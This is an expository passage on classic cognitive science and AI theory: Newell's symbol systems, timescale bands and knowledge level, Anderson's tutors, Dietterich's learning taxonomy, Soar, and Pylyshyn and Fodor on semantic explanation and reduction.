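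### Physical symbol systems

The adding machine in the first section has no symbol level in Newell's sense. Its strokes stand for numbers, but no arrangement of strokes will make it subtract. In a programmable computer, by contrast, some of the patterns in memory determine what the machine does next.

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, called machines of this kind physical symbol systems. Symbols are physical patterns, and expressions are structures made of symbols. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Two definitions connect these parts:

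- An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.
- The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system, given the expression, can carry out that process.

In the instruction ADD 12, the 12 designates a memory cell because the computer can use it to reach the cell's contents. The whole instruction designates a process, and the computer interprets it by performing the addition. Newell and colleagues explain that a machine needs designation because it can't gather everything a computation will use in one place beforehand. Finding out what the computation will use would generally mean running it first. A symbol lets the machine fetch material stored elsewhere when the computation needs it.

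Newell and Simon also required that any symbol can designate any expression, and that every process the machine can perform has an expression that designates it. The machine can create any expression and modify it in any way. Expressions last until something changes or deletes them, and there is room for an essentially unlimited number. A system that meets all these conditions is a universal machine, which can compute anything that any computer can. Real computers fail the last condition because their memories are finite. Newell and colleagues thought that such failures often do little harm, though they knew of no theory of how close to universal a system has to be.

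The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. A generally intelligent neural network with no symbols would therefore refute the hypothesis. Newell and Simon said that it could be false, and compared it to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells.

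Port, in *‘Physical Symbol Systems’ and Human Cognition*, collects passages from a 1980 paper in which Newell suggested that the symbols in this definition are the same symbols people use every day, so that "humans are instances of physical symbol systems". Each new task that a programmed computer performs is some evidence for the sufficiency half of the hypothesis. But a program's success can't show that people work the same way, so the case for the necessity half relied on human flexibility, and on the fact that programmable machines were the best-understood way of achieving that flexibility.

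### From milliseconds to months

If people are symbol systems, something in the brain must perform the function of the register-transfer level. Newell and colleagues assigned this role to neural circuits, which are highly parallel and process continuous signals. The argument from technology doesn't apply to brains, because nobody builds them to a specification. In *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell separated the levels of human action by timescale. *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (Anderson, 2002) reproduces his scale.

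| Band | Duration in seconds | Everyday units | System or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 10⁻⁴ | 100 microseconds | Organelle (a structure inside a cell) |
| Biological | 10⁻³ | 1 millisecond | Neuron |
| Biological | 10⁻² | 10 milliseconds | Neural circuit |
| Cognitive | 10⁻¹ | 100 milliseconds | Deliberate act |
| Cognitive | 10⁰ | 1 second | Operation |
| Cognitive | 10¹ | 10 seconds | Unit task |
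| Rational | 10² to 10⁴ | Minutes to hours | Task |
| Social | 10⁵ to 10⁷ | Days to months | None named |

Moving attention to part of a screen is a deliberate act. Inserting a line of text or rewriting an equation once is a unit task, which people tend to finish before they think about the rest of the job. Editing a whole page is a task. Anderson's example for the social band is a semester course, which involves about 100 hours of study.

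Each level is roughly ten times slower than the one below. Some slowing is unavoidable if a step at one level consists of several steps at the level below, as the ADD instruction consists of several transfers. The factor need not be exactly ten, and the scale gives only orders of magnitude.

The scale limits how the brain could produce a quick response. If a neuron takes about a millisecond to act, about 1,000 neural events can happen in a row in one second. A neural circuit takes about 10 milliseconds, so a second allows 100 circuit steps. Ludwig (2005) reports that Newell placed access to symbols at this speed, which would allow about 100 symbol accesses per second. Deliberate acts take about 100 milliseconds, so only ten can happen in a second.

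A person can recognize a familiar printed word in less than a second. If the brain compared that word with 20,000 stored words one at a time, at 10 milliseconds each, the search could take 200 seconds. Even at one millisecond each, it could take 20 seconds. The brain must therefore use far fewer successive steps, for example by comparing the printed word with many stored words at once. Billions of neurons can work in parallel, so the time limit restricts only the number of steps that must happen one after another.

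Notes for a Bowdoin College course on *Unified Theories of Cognition* make the same point about object recognition, where the speed of neurons and the speed of recognition together rule out many algorithms. A fact about implementation thus eliminates candidate algorithms before anyone runs an experiment on how people perform the task. This supports the critics of Marr who said that studying the brain should guide the search for its algorithms.

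The inference is stronger for neurons than for symbols. Physiologists can measure how fast a neuron fires, but the 10 milliseconds for a symbol access is an estimate. Soar, Newell's computer model of human cognition, uses the same kind of estimate. It consists of if–then rules called productions, and Anderson notes that Newell gave some of them a duration of about 10 milliseconds and justified this by what he knew about neural firing. Because Newell built that timing into Soar, the model can't be independent evidence for it.

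Newell thought the limits loosen as the time available grows. Someone with half a second has to use whatever the architecture does quickly, but someone with an hour can try several methods, check the answer and start again. The outcome then depends mostly on the person's goals and knowledge, so the rational band comes close to the knowledge level. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird therefore concluded that researchers who want to study the architecture should look at very fast responses, in which learned methods have had little time to obscure its effects.

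Newell said less about the social band. West and Shaeen later extended his scheme, without testing it, by arguing that his levels also provide a foundation for understanding social interaction and culture.

### Anderson's attempt to connect the bands

Newell expected the details of the architecture to matter little in the rational band and not at all in the social band. Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, challenged this with evidence from education. Many effects in laboratory psychology are as small as 10 milliseconds, and a 100-hour course lasts 36 million times as long. He asked whether the learning in such a course breaks down into learning at each smaller scale, whether attending to the smaller scale improves teaching, and whether models of cognition can produce that improvement.

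The answers are clearest at about 10 seconds, the scale of the unit task. Anderson's group built computer tutors that divide a typical course into about 500 if–then rules and track which ones each student has learned. Under one rule in the geometry tutor, for example, a student who wants to prove two triangles congruent starts by proving that corresponding parts are congruent. Students learned more slowly when the tutor gave the same feedback on larger chunks of work. They learned better when it chose problems to exercise the rules they found difficult. Anderson counted this as support on all three questions.

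At the scale of a few tenths of a second, Anderson relied on eye movements. Kevin Gluck had found that students using an algebra tutor left about 40% of its messages unread. Anderson and Scott Douglass therefore built a version that tracked students' eyes and gave short spoken prompts. For example, if a student made an error and had looked at the formula for less than a quarter of a second, or not at all, the tutor suggested using it. Students with this tutor reached the same level of mastery 20% faster.

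Anderson recognized that the prompts might have worked simply by getting students to read more. He replied that, over four days, students with the ordinary tutor spent less and less time looking at the formula, while students who got the prompts kept looking at it. This reply is weak because the prompts had told those students to use the formula. The faster learning is better evidence that fine timing can help a teacher. No running model of the student chose the prompts, so Anderson left open the question about models at this scale.

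For effects of around 10 milliseconds, Anderson turned to ACT-R, his group's model of human cognition. ACT-R gives each stored fact an activation A, and a fact with higher activation is quicker to retrieve. In one experiment, people spent ten days learning to recognize sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. For a fact that someone has practised n times, the model has approximately

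A = ½ ln n + ⅓ Σ (1.5 − ln f)

where the sum covers the three main words in the sentence and f is the number of facts linked to each word. The predicted recognition time in milliseconds is

T = 597 + 890 e^(−A)

The 597 milliseconds cover reading the words and pressing a key. The rest is retrieval time, which shrinks with the square root of practice, so four times the practice halves it. If the person and the place each appear in three sentences instead of one, retrieval takes 3^(2/3), or about 2.1, times as long. A little over four times as much practice would cancel that increase. The model's predictions correlated at .986 with the measured times. By the end, people recognized the sentences with shared words faster than they had recognized the easier ones at the start.

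A good fit to recognition times does not show that milliseconds matter in a classroom. The closest evidence that they do came from Lisa Haverty, who had seventh-grade students practise either the 17-times or the 19-times table. They then looked for patterns in sequences such as 38, 57, 76, which are multiples of 19. Students solved 37% of the problems that matched the table they had practised and 21% of those that did not. In another study the figures were 35% and 25%.

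Anderson did not consider this sufficient, because nobody had used timing at the 10-millisecond scale to decide what a student should practise. A second, simpler problem is that practice gave students new knowledge as well as faster access to it, because Haverty had chosen tables they were unlikely to know. Newell's account already predicts that people who know more will solve more problems. An experiment showing that he was wrong about the higher bands would need students who know the same facts and differ only in how quickly they retrieve them.

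Anderson also found that small events are hard to interpret without the larger ones. Dario Salvucci recorded students' eye movements as they solved equations such as 5x/9 = 35/3. When one student's gaze landed near the division sign on the left, the student might have been reading the sign, the 5 or the 9, or getting an overview of the equation. Salvucci's program resolved such cases by finding the most probable interpretation of the whole sequence of eye movements, given the methods students could use, and it was more accurate than human coders. Anderson suggested that researchers may need two bridges, one from the course down to the unit task and another from the unit task down to its parts.

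## What did Newell's knowledge level add to the program?

The knowledge level describes a system only by what the system knows about the world and what it is trying to achieve. It leaves out the data structures and operations that make up the symbol level.

### The confusion over representation

Shortly before Newell's 1980 address, Ron Brachman and Brian Smith had sent AI researchers a questionnaire on knowledge representation. They received about eighty replies, averaging about ten single-spaced pages each. One respondent called standard practice in the area "the scandal of AI", and Newell found no consensus in the replies on any question of substance.

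An older dispute was about logic. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a proof method designed for computers, and many researchers hoped it would serve as a general reasoning engine. Within about five years it had turned out to be too weak for theorems that people find hard, or for tasks such as planning a robot's actions. Many researchers concluded that logic itself was bad for AI.

Researchers also treated choosing a good representation as if it required some special intelligence. A favourite example was a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, and the question of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 remaining squares. There are far too many arrangements for a program to try them all. But every domino covers one black square and one white, and opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can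 work. Nobody knew how to write a program that would think of counting colours.

Newell thought these problems all arose because nobody had said what knowledge is and how it differs from the structures that represent it.

### Agents and the principle of rationality

Newell hypothesised that another system level, the knowledge level, lies immediately above the symbol level. Its medium is knowledge, and its law of behaviour is the principle of rationality. He meant this as a scientific claim that could be "dead wrong".

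A system at the knowledge level is an agent with a body, knowledge and goals. The body is whatever lets the agent act on its surroundings, and Newell simplified it to a set of actions. The agent's knowledge has no size limit, and none of it disappears. Each goal is knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about.

The principle of rationality is that if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Selecting an action here means only adding it to a list of candidates. Newell added two auxiliary principles. If several actions lead to the same goal, the agent selects all of them. If it has two goals, it keeps only the actions that lead to both.

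Suppose a commuter wants to reach the station by nine, spend less than £5 and stay dry, and knows which actions will achieve each goal:

- Station by nine: A₁ = {bus, taxi, bicycle}
- Less than £5: A₂ = {bus, bicycle, walk}
- Stay dry: A₃ = {bus, taxi}

The first two goals leave A₁ ∩ A₂ = {bus, bicycle}, and adding the third leaves only {bus}, so an observer can predict the bus. On a sunny day, when every option is dry, the observer could predict only "bus or bicycle". If a strike has stopped the buses and the commuter knows about it, "bus" drops out of all three sets and they no longer share any action. If the commuter has not heard about the strike, "bus" stays in all three sets, because a limit on action affects what an agent selects only if the agent knows about it. The observer should then expect the commuter to wait a long time at the bus stop.

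Further principles can settle some of the remaining cases, for example by ranking goals or calculating expected values when outcomes are uncertain. But Newell argued that no set of such principles would always determine the action. A theorist could instead list the agent's preferences between all possible outcomes in every situation. Newell thought this would abandon the project, because the list would determine every choice directly and the agent's knowledge of its surroundings would no longer explain anything.

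### Knowledge as what an observer ascribes

Newell defined knowledge as "whatever can be ascribed to an agent" such that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. Such knowledge need not be true. Philosophers, who usually require knowledge to be true and justified, would call most of it belief. The definition also assumes that knowledge is about the world, but does not explain how it comes to be about the world.

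Newell illustrated the definition with a diagram of an observer and an agent. The observer ascribes knowledge K and goals G to the agent. The agent physically has a symbol system S, which picks the actions that suit K and G. The observer must know K itself, as well as knowing that the agent has it. But the observer is also an agent and physically has only another symbol system, S′, so neither of them contains an object that is K, even though both know it.

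The observer can easily predict what the agent will do because K concerns surroundings that both can see. The observer imagines having the agent's goals and works out what to do, without a theory of how S operates.

Newell argued that no finite structure can capture what an agent knows about the world, so S cannot be the knowledge itself. A chess player looking at a position may ask whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on. Any of the answers might affect the player's choice. An observer who tried to write out the knowledge as a table of which action achieves which goal in which circumstances would never finish. The agent has to generate the entries as it needs them.

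One objection is that the player and the chess position are both finite. Newell answered that an observer who does not know how the agent works cannot set a limit in advance on the facts the agent might use. This is a good reason not to equate knowledge with any list such an observer could write, but it does not show that the agent's knowledge is infinite, since someone who knew how the agent works might be able to state the limit.

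### Representation as knowledge plus access

Newell specified what each part of the knowledge level corresponds to at the symbol level.

| Knowledge level | Symbol level |
|---|---|
| Agent | The whole symbol system |
| Actions | Symbol systems connected to sensors and effectors |
| Knowledge | Data structures and the processes that use them |
| Goals | More data structures and processes, which encode knowledge of the goals |
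| Principle of rationality | The whole problem-solving process |

Newell summed up the relation in a slogan, "Representation = Knowledge + Access". A representation encodes a body of knowledge and makes some parts of it easier to extract than others. In the chessboard puzzle, anyone who knows the rules has all the information needed to show that the dominoes will not fit. Counting colours makes the answer easy to reach, while trying out arrangements takes an impractical amount of computation. The slogan partly explains what makes a representation good, but it does not give a programmer a way to find one.

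The slogan also suggests a way to settle the dispute over logic. Resolution failed as a means of access because proofs took too long to find, but logic could still be the right language for analysing what a system knows, whatever data structures the system uses. John McCarthy, the leading advocate of logic in AI, flatly disagreed when Newell once suggested to him in public that logic was for analysing knowledge and not for agents to reason with.

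Newell sorted other research in the same way. The medical program MYCIN mattered mainly for the expert knowledge it captured, and it used well-understood methods to process that knowledge. Hans Berliner's backgammon program added nothing to what people knew about backgammon, but a better way of combining its evaluations of a position improved it greatly.

In practice, people mix the two levels. Someone predicting what a friend will do allows for the friend forgetting things, though a pure knowledge-level agent never forgets. Programmers also mix the levels when they describe one component of a program as if it were an agent. For example, the speech-understanding system Hearsay II had modules called knowledge sources, each responsible for a subject such as syntax or the sound patterns of speech. A designer can decide what knowledge such a module should have before deciding how it will work.

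Describing a system's components at the knowledge level risks explaining its intelligence by a homunculus, a smaller intelligent being inside it. Newell thought this was not a problem as long as the designer eventually replaced every such description with a symbol-level one. Even a very simple component can fit a knowledge-level description, because the designer can limit its goals and surroundings.

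### "The Lady, or the Tiger?"

The knowledge level breaks all four of Newell's rules for computer levels. Every agent has the same few parts in the same arrangement, so variety comes from what agents know, want and can do rather than from their structure. Behaviour does not result from local effects, because the principle of rationality connects all of an agent's knowledge and goals to its actions at once. Newell compared this principle to Fermat's principle in optics, which identifies the path of a light ray by the time the whole journey takes. Knowledge is also not a passive medium, because having it requires processes as well as data structures.

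The most serious departure is that a full description of an agent may not determine what it does. Newell's example was Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?". A king discovers that his daughter has a lover, and forces the man to open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he will have to marry. The princess finds out which door is which, and that the woman is her chief rival. She signals to her lover which door to choose, and he opens it at once. The story ends without revealing what is behind it.

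Even someone who knew everything the princess knew could not deduce which door she chose. She wants her lover to live and her rival not to have him, but no action achieves both, and there may be no higher principle that settles the conflict. Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may be describable only at the symbol level.

Andrew Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level – A Philosophical Enrichment for the Next Twenty Years*, objects that relying on symbol-level detail for predictions threatens to make the knowledge level redundant. Newell's theory does not indicate how much detail an observer has to add, and in the extreme case the prediction would depend entirely on that detail. Basden also points out that observers can predict better without leaving the knowledge level. They would expect a generous princess to choose the lady and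 a jealous one to choose the tiger. That amounts to ranking her goals, which Newell allowed, but it helps only if she has a settled ranking.

Basden also argues that the symbol level has its own gaps. Suppose a program stores a number, frees the memory that holds it, and then reads from the same place after another program has used it. The number will seem to have changed at random, and the program's own assignments do not explain why. The comparison is limited, because a programmer would call this a bug and fix it, whereas the princess is not malfunctioning.

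### Does anyone know all the consequences of what they know?

In Newell's theory, if an observer can write an agent's knowledge as a set of logical statements, the agent knows everything that follows from them. Philosophers had repeatedly considered and rejected this idea because counterexamples are easy to find. A person may know P and know that P implies Q without concluding Q, and nobody knows all the theorems just from learning a set of axioms.

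Newell accepted the counterexamples and replied that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is good for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of figures, but poor for predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they just looked up, or what they will make of new axioms in a short time. He recognized that calling a theory an approximation can excuse any failure. But he argued that AI also had a theory of the symbol level, which describes how agents search for the consequences they need, and so can explain where the knowledge level fails.

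This is a reasonable defence of the two levels together, but a weaker one of the knowledge level alone, which does not distinguish an easy inference from a nearly impossible one. Basden gives the example of a chess novice who has just learned the rules. The same things follow from the rules for the novice as for an expert, so in a knowledge-level description both know equally well how to win.

The novice example also shows a tension in Newell's definition. A novice who wants to win but misses a winning move did not know that move if knowledge is whatever makes an agent's behaviour count as rational, but did know it if knowledge includes everything that follows from the rules.

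### Dietterich's three kinds of learning

In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich resolves the tension for computer programs by asking what a program would do with unlimited time and memory. A program lacks a piece of knowledge only if no amount of processing would make it act as if it had that knowledge. Newell had noticed that programmers already talk this way, for example when they say a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it does not know the rule about repeated positions.

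By Dietterich's definition, a program learns at the knowledge level if this idealized description of it changes over time. He divides learning programs into three kinds by whether they meet this definition and whether an observer can predict their behaviour from the principle of rationality.

| Example | Does its idealized knowledge change? | Does the principle predict its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
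| Safe-to-stack program | No | Yes |
| Prolog | Yes | Yes |
| ID3 | Yes | No |

The safe-to-stack program decides whether one object can safely rest on another. It starts with a general theory from which it can slowly prove the answer for any pair of objects. When the program is shown an object with a volume of 3 and a density of 2 that sits safely on one with a volume of 5 and a density of 4, it works out why and extracts a shortcut, which is to compare their weights (volume times density). Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning, because the program then runs much faster but could already have given every answer with unlimited time.

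Prolog is a programming language for storing facts and drawing conclusions from them. Given that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, a Prolog program will confirm that Socrates is mortal. It cannot confirm that Homer is mortal, however long it runs, until someone enters the fact that Homer is a man. The program then has new knowledge, and we can use the principle of rationality to predict how it will use that knowledge.

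ID3 learns general rules from examples. After seeing one small red square labelled "pretty", it classifies everything as pretty. After seeing a large black square labelled "ugly", it switches to the rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. A rule based on size would fit both examples equally well, but it would classify a small black circle as pretty, while the colour rule classifies it as ugly. To predict which rule ID3 will choose, an observer has to look at the program itself, which favours the smallest decision tree that fits the examples. Researchers call this kind of built-in preference a bias.

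The principle of rationality therefore cannot predict learning from examples, a large gap in a theory of intelligent behaviour. Dietterich suggests either adding a theory of plausible reasoning or looking for methods that work well in particular environments. He counts research on early neural networks among the attempts to find useful biases.

The classification also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. The program LEX solved calculus problems and learned which methods to try first. Given unlimited time, it could have solved the same problems before this learning, so LEX as a whole showed only symbol-level learning. But the component that recommended methods started with no recommendations and acquired them from examples, so it learned at the knowledge level. Anyone who treats the parts of a program as agents should expect cases where a part gains knowledge that the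 whole does not.

### How close did Soar come?

Newell and his colleagues later used the knowledge level as a standard for judging Soar, their model of cognition built from if–then rules. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) call a system intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system, which would use everything it knows in every choice. They treat generality separately, as the range of goals, knowledge and interactions a system can handle. By this standard, a program that knew only noughts and crosses and used all of that knowledge would be perfectly intelligent but not at all general.

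Soar can retrieve its knowledge in several ways, some of which take more computation than others. The least demanding is for a single rule to match the current situation and add its contents to working memory. Several rules can also fire in succession before Soar makes its next decision, each providing the cue for another. If the rules still do not determine what to do, Soar creates a subgoal and searches through possible steps. This search is slow, but with enough resources it can retrieve anything in the system's knowledge level. A process called chunking then stores the result as a new rule, so Soar can retrieve it directly next time.

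Chunking thus improves access. Dietterich concludes that chunking alone can produce only symbol-level learning, like the safe-to-stack program's shortcut. But he notes that Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell had shown in *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar* (1987) how Soar could also use chunking to store new information from outside.

Memorizing through chunking turned out to be awkward, because chunking builds a new rule's conditions from whatever the result depended on. Suppose Soar reads the nonsense word "gaf" in a list and memorizes it by copying it. The new rule will retrieve "gaf" only when "gaf" is already in working memory, so it can't help Soar recall the list. The solution was for Soar to assemble the word from letters it could already retrieve, using the word it was reading only to guide its choice of letters. Chunking leaves such guidance out of the new rule's conditions.

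In their 1989 analysis, Rosenbloom and colleagues found that Soar adequately supported procedural knowledge, which covers what actions are available, when to choose them and how to perform them. Significant questions remained about its support for knowledge of past events and of facts about the world, mainly because Soar could learn only through chunking. They did not try to measure how intelligent Soar was, and they acknowledged that they had no account of how its mechanisms approximate the principle of rationality, which they considered the most important missing piece. Without that account, the analysis can show what knowledge Soar can store and retrieve, but not how closely its behavior matches that of a rational agent with the same knowledge.

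### Is it still a system level?

Newell maintained that the knowledge level still fit a broader notion of a level, although the four surprises break every rule for levels and may disqualify it. Later, in *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he introduced the term "weak" for a level where facts about lower levels help determine what the system will do next, according to Basden's companion paper, *The Knowledge Level – The First Twenty Years* (2001). The term suits the knowledge level, but using it concedes that the knowledge level lacks the independence from lower levels that made the others so useful to engineers.

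Newell argued that levels are real because a description such as "logic circuit" can be false of a machine. It is harder to say what would make a knowledge-level description false, because an observer can always find some combination of knowledge and goals that fits what an agent has already done. Dietterich imagines watching Garfield, the cartoon cat, walk to the refrigerator and eat everything in it. Garfield may be hungry, he may want to weigh as much as possible, or he may believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it. Any of these would make his behaviour rational.

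Evidence that a system has a knowledge level therefore has to come from new situations, not from a good fit to past behaviour. If Garfield is hungry, he should also walk across the room to a plate of lasagna, but if he only fears an explosion, he has no reason to. A system whose behaviour kept contradicting such predictions would not have a knowledge level in any useful sense, so the hypothesis can be tested for a particular system in a particular range of situations.

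This supports a conditional realism, close to the one that Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, attribute to Newell. They read him as a pragmatist, for whom the reality of a general concept is tied to its practical effects, and conclude that the knowledge level is real in some contexts and not in others. Newell himself stated his realism with fewer qualifications, and few people who used the knowledge level adopted that realism. According to Basden, his address had 328 citations by May 2001, more than any of his other papers. Yet Newell complained a decade after giving it that "no one has taken seriously" the proposition that he had not invented the knowledge level. Dietterich's taxonomy shows why people who used the idea could ignore that proposition, since the taxonomy works equally well if the knowledge level is only a way of describing programs.

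## Why did Pylyshyn think physical descriptions miss generalizations?

Newell offered the knowledge level as a hypothesis that might be wrong. Pylyshyn made a stronger claim for his semantic level, which explains what people do by the content of their beliefs and goals. He argued that without this level, scientists cannot state some of the most reliable regularities in behaviour.

### The witness and the poster

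Early in his 1984 book, Pylyshyn describes a pedestrian who starts across a street as a car speeds down it. The driver brakes, and the car skids into a pole. The pedestrian hesitates, looks in at the driver's window, runs to a telephone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone can predict that he will dial another 1.

The prediction depends on what the pedestrian knows and wants. He believes he saw an accident, knows that the emergency number is 911, and wants to get help. Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, quotes the variations that Pylyshyn used to support this. If someone had told the pedestrian beforehand that a television crew was rehearsing there, he would not call, even though the scene could be physically identical. He would still call if he had only heard the driver's cries or learned of the crash from a passer-by, although the scene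 would be physically very different. If his arm were in a cast, he might ask someone else to dial, which involves different movements but is still a way of phoning for help.

Another of Pylyshyn's examples, in *What is Cognitive Science*, was aimed at the behaviourists, psychologists who wanted to explain behaviour without mentioning meanings or beliefs. He points out that they recruited subjects for their experiments by putting up posters. A poster might offer money or course credit to anyone who came to a certain room at a certain time. The psychologist could reword it or change the layout and expect the same people to come. But changing "will pay" to "won't pay" would barely change the poster physically and would keep nearly everyone away.

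The argument has four steps:

1. Some regularities in behaviour hold over classes of events that share a meaning, such as all the sentences that offer a reader money for taking part.
2. Such a class is open-ended, and its members have no physical property in common that sets them apart from other events.
3. A physical description can therefore explain each instance, but it misses the regularity, because it gives a different account every time.
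4. To state the regularity, a science has to classify events by their content.

Pylyshyn accepted that someone could, in principle, trace the light from the crash to the pedestrian's eyes and follow its effects through his nerves to his finger. That would explain why the finger moved, but not what the movement had in common with asking a stranger to make the call.

### Three levels and a calculator

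In his 1980 article *Computation and cognition*, Pylyshyn called the general idea the proprietary vocabulary hypothesis. It holds that there is a natural domain of human functioning, roughly perceiving, reasoning and acting, that a science can cover entirely in its own vocabulary. The domain excludes regularities that belong to physics, such as the fact that people accelerate when they fall off buildings. Pylyshyn proposed cognitive penetrability as a test of which processes belong in the domain.

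The 1980 article describes the special vocabulary as "formal symbolic or algorithmic". The 1984 book separates symbols from their content, which gives three levels. The physical level explains why alcohol slows people's reactions and why memory gets worse with age. The symbolic level describes the codes that store a system's information and the rules that operate on them. The semantic level explains behaviour by what the codes represent. Pylyshyn gives the example of a computer model of an economy that makes a wrong prediction. The explanation might be a mistake in the economics (semantic), a bug in the program (symbolic) or a power failure (physical).

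He also lists nine questions that someone might ask about a calculator. This selection covers the different kinds of answer.

| Question | What the answer has to describe |
|---|---|
| Why is the printing faint? | Electrical and mechanical parts |
| Why does a sine take longer than a sum? | The algorithm |
| Why is the logarithm of 1 especially quick? | The algorithm, and whether it stores some answers in advance |
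| Why is the last digit sometimes wrong by 1? | The size of the registers and the rule for rounding |
| Why does the √ key give what appears to be the square root? | The algorithm, and the mathematical function it computes |

The calculator's register size explains the wrong last digit, and it is part of what Pylyshyn called the functional architecture. For example, a calculator that keeps eight decimal places and discards the rest will give 2 ÷ 3 as 0.66666666, whereas a person rounding by hand would write 0.66666667. Pylyshyn placed the functional architecture between the physical and symbolic levels. Register size is not a physical property in his sense, because the same explanation would apply to calculators built from quite different parts.

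Explaining the square-root key requires the semantic level because the key's algorithm only turns some numerals into others. To prove that the algorithm always produces square roots, a mathematician has to say which numbers the numerals stand for. The poster example gives a different reason to mention content, because it depends on a class of physically varied stimuli. The mathematician would need to mention numbers even if only one calculator existed and its keys always worked the same way.

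### How can content affect anything?

People may attend a lecture because they believe there will be a talk, and Pylyshyn notes that this explanation is still true if the speaker never arrives. Similarly, King Arthur's knights rode out because they believed they could find the Holy Grail, whether or not it existed. A cause has to exist, and most scientists assume it has to be physical, so it is puzzling how a belief about something that does not exist can explain what people do.

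Pylyshyn's answer was that a system encodes its beliefs in physical symbols, and the physical form of the symbols does the causing. One of his examples is an inference about a man called John. Suppose a computer stores two strings, in which P stands for "John is married to Mary" and Q for "John is married to Susan":

P or Q

not Q

The computer follows a rule. Whenever it finds one string with "or" in the middle and another made up of "not" followed by the right-hand part of the first, it writes down the left-hand part, in this case P. Its circuits compare patterns of voltage and don't respond to anything about marriage. But if the two stored strings are true, the new one is too, so an observer can correctly predict that the computer will conclude that John is married to Mary.

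This arrangement works only if different contents have different codes. If one pattern of voltages stood for both Mary and Susan, the computer could not treat them differently, and its behaviour would no longer depend on the content. A system may still have several codes for the same content, which becomes important in the dispute with Stich.

Pylyshyn regarded computers as an existence proof that a physical system's behaviour can be explained by what it represents. A computer running a diagnostic program obeys physical laws, yet the program's recommendations also make sense in terms of what it represents about symptoms and diseases. Explaining behaviour by content therefore doesn't require anything supernatural, although the example does not settle what makes a particular code stand for a disease. On this view, voltages still cause everything the computer does, so the case for mentioning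 content has to rest on the generalizations that physical descriptions miss.

### Fodor and the special sciences

The argument's structure comes largely from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who later collaborated with Pylyshyn. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, was attacking the view that every science must eventually reduce to physics. A special science is any science other than basic physics, such as economics or psychology. Suppose one of them has a law that S events bring about T events. To reduce it in the sense Fodor had in mind, scientists need a physical kind P that lawfully goes with S, a physical kind Q that lawfully goes with T, and a physical law connecting them:

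S ↔ P,  T ↔ Q,  P → Q

His example was Gresham's law, often summarized as "bad money drives out good". In Campbell's version, a mint treats one gold coin as worth ten silver coins while the market values it at eleven. People then find better uses for gold coins than spending them, and the coins disappear from circulation. Fodor was willing to assume that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills and some involve signing a cheque, so the physical description of S is a long list:

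S ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if this list matched a kind that physics recognizes. He also denied that joining laws with "or" makes another law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. But he did not think it was a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat.

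Fodor accepted token physicalism, the view that each particular event is a physical event, but rejected type physicalism, the view that every property mentioned in a scientific law is a physical property. Pylyshyn needed the same combination, since he said that one could give a physical account of each telephone call but that no physical account covered them all.

The list also explains why laws about people have exceptions. A higher law holds without exception only if each item P₁, P₂ and so on leads by physical law to some event that counts as T. If one of them does not, the higher law fails in that case, though no physical law is broken. For example, a witness may mean to call for help but faint at the telephone, and the explanation is physiological.

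Fodor's argument gives a reason to think that psychology needs its own categories, but it does not show step 4, that these categories classify mental states by their content, or what the states are about. Economics also has its own categories, and an economist can classify coins as money without claiming that the coins are about anything. Pylyshyn had to establish step 4 separately.

### Kim's objection

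Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that multiple realizability creates a problem for psychology, although philosophers generally took it to support Fodor. Pain might be realized by one neural state in humans, another in reptiles and a quite different state in Martians. Fodor had said that a mixed list of physical kinds is not a kind and cannot appear in a law. Kim asked why pain should be any better suited to appear in a law if it is always realized by a state on such a list.

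Kim compared pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who has examined many green pieces of jade, all of them jadeite, has no grounds to conclude that all jade is green, because they have no evidence about nephrite. Kim concluded that kinds with many realizers are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes and disputes this claim in *Emergence Unscathed*. On Kim's view, psychology would divide into a science of human minds, a science of reptile minds and so on, each with its own physical basis.

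This objection uses step 2 to argue against step 1. If the members of a class have nothing physical in common, Kim's reasoning suggests that no single regularity covers them, so physical descriptions don't leave one out.

Fodor had partly anticipated this. Any two things, however different physically, share an indefinite number of properties, and he saw no reason why some of these should not support laws. For example, an engineer who counts the steps the transistor adding machine takes for a few sums has evidence about the water-pipe machine, because both follow the same procedure. Nothing comparable connects the colours of the two minerals called jade.

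The reply shows that mixed classes can support generalizations, but not why they so often do. When Fodor later defended his view against Kim, he asked why there is anything except physics, and Loewer (2009) takes up that question in *Why is there anything except physics*. The question is easy to answer for the adding machines, because somebody designed both of them to add.

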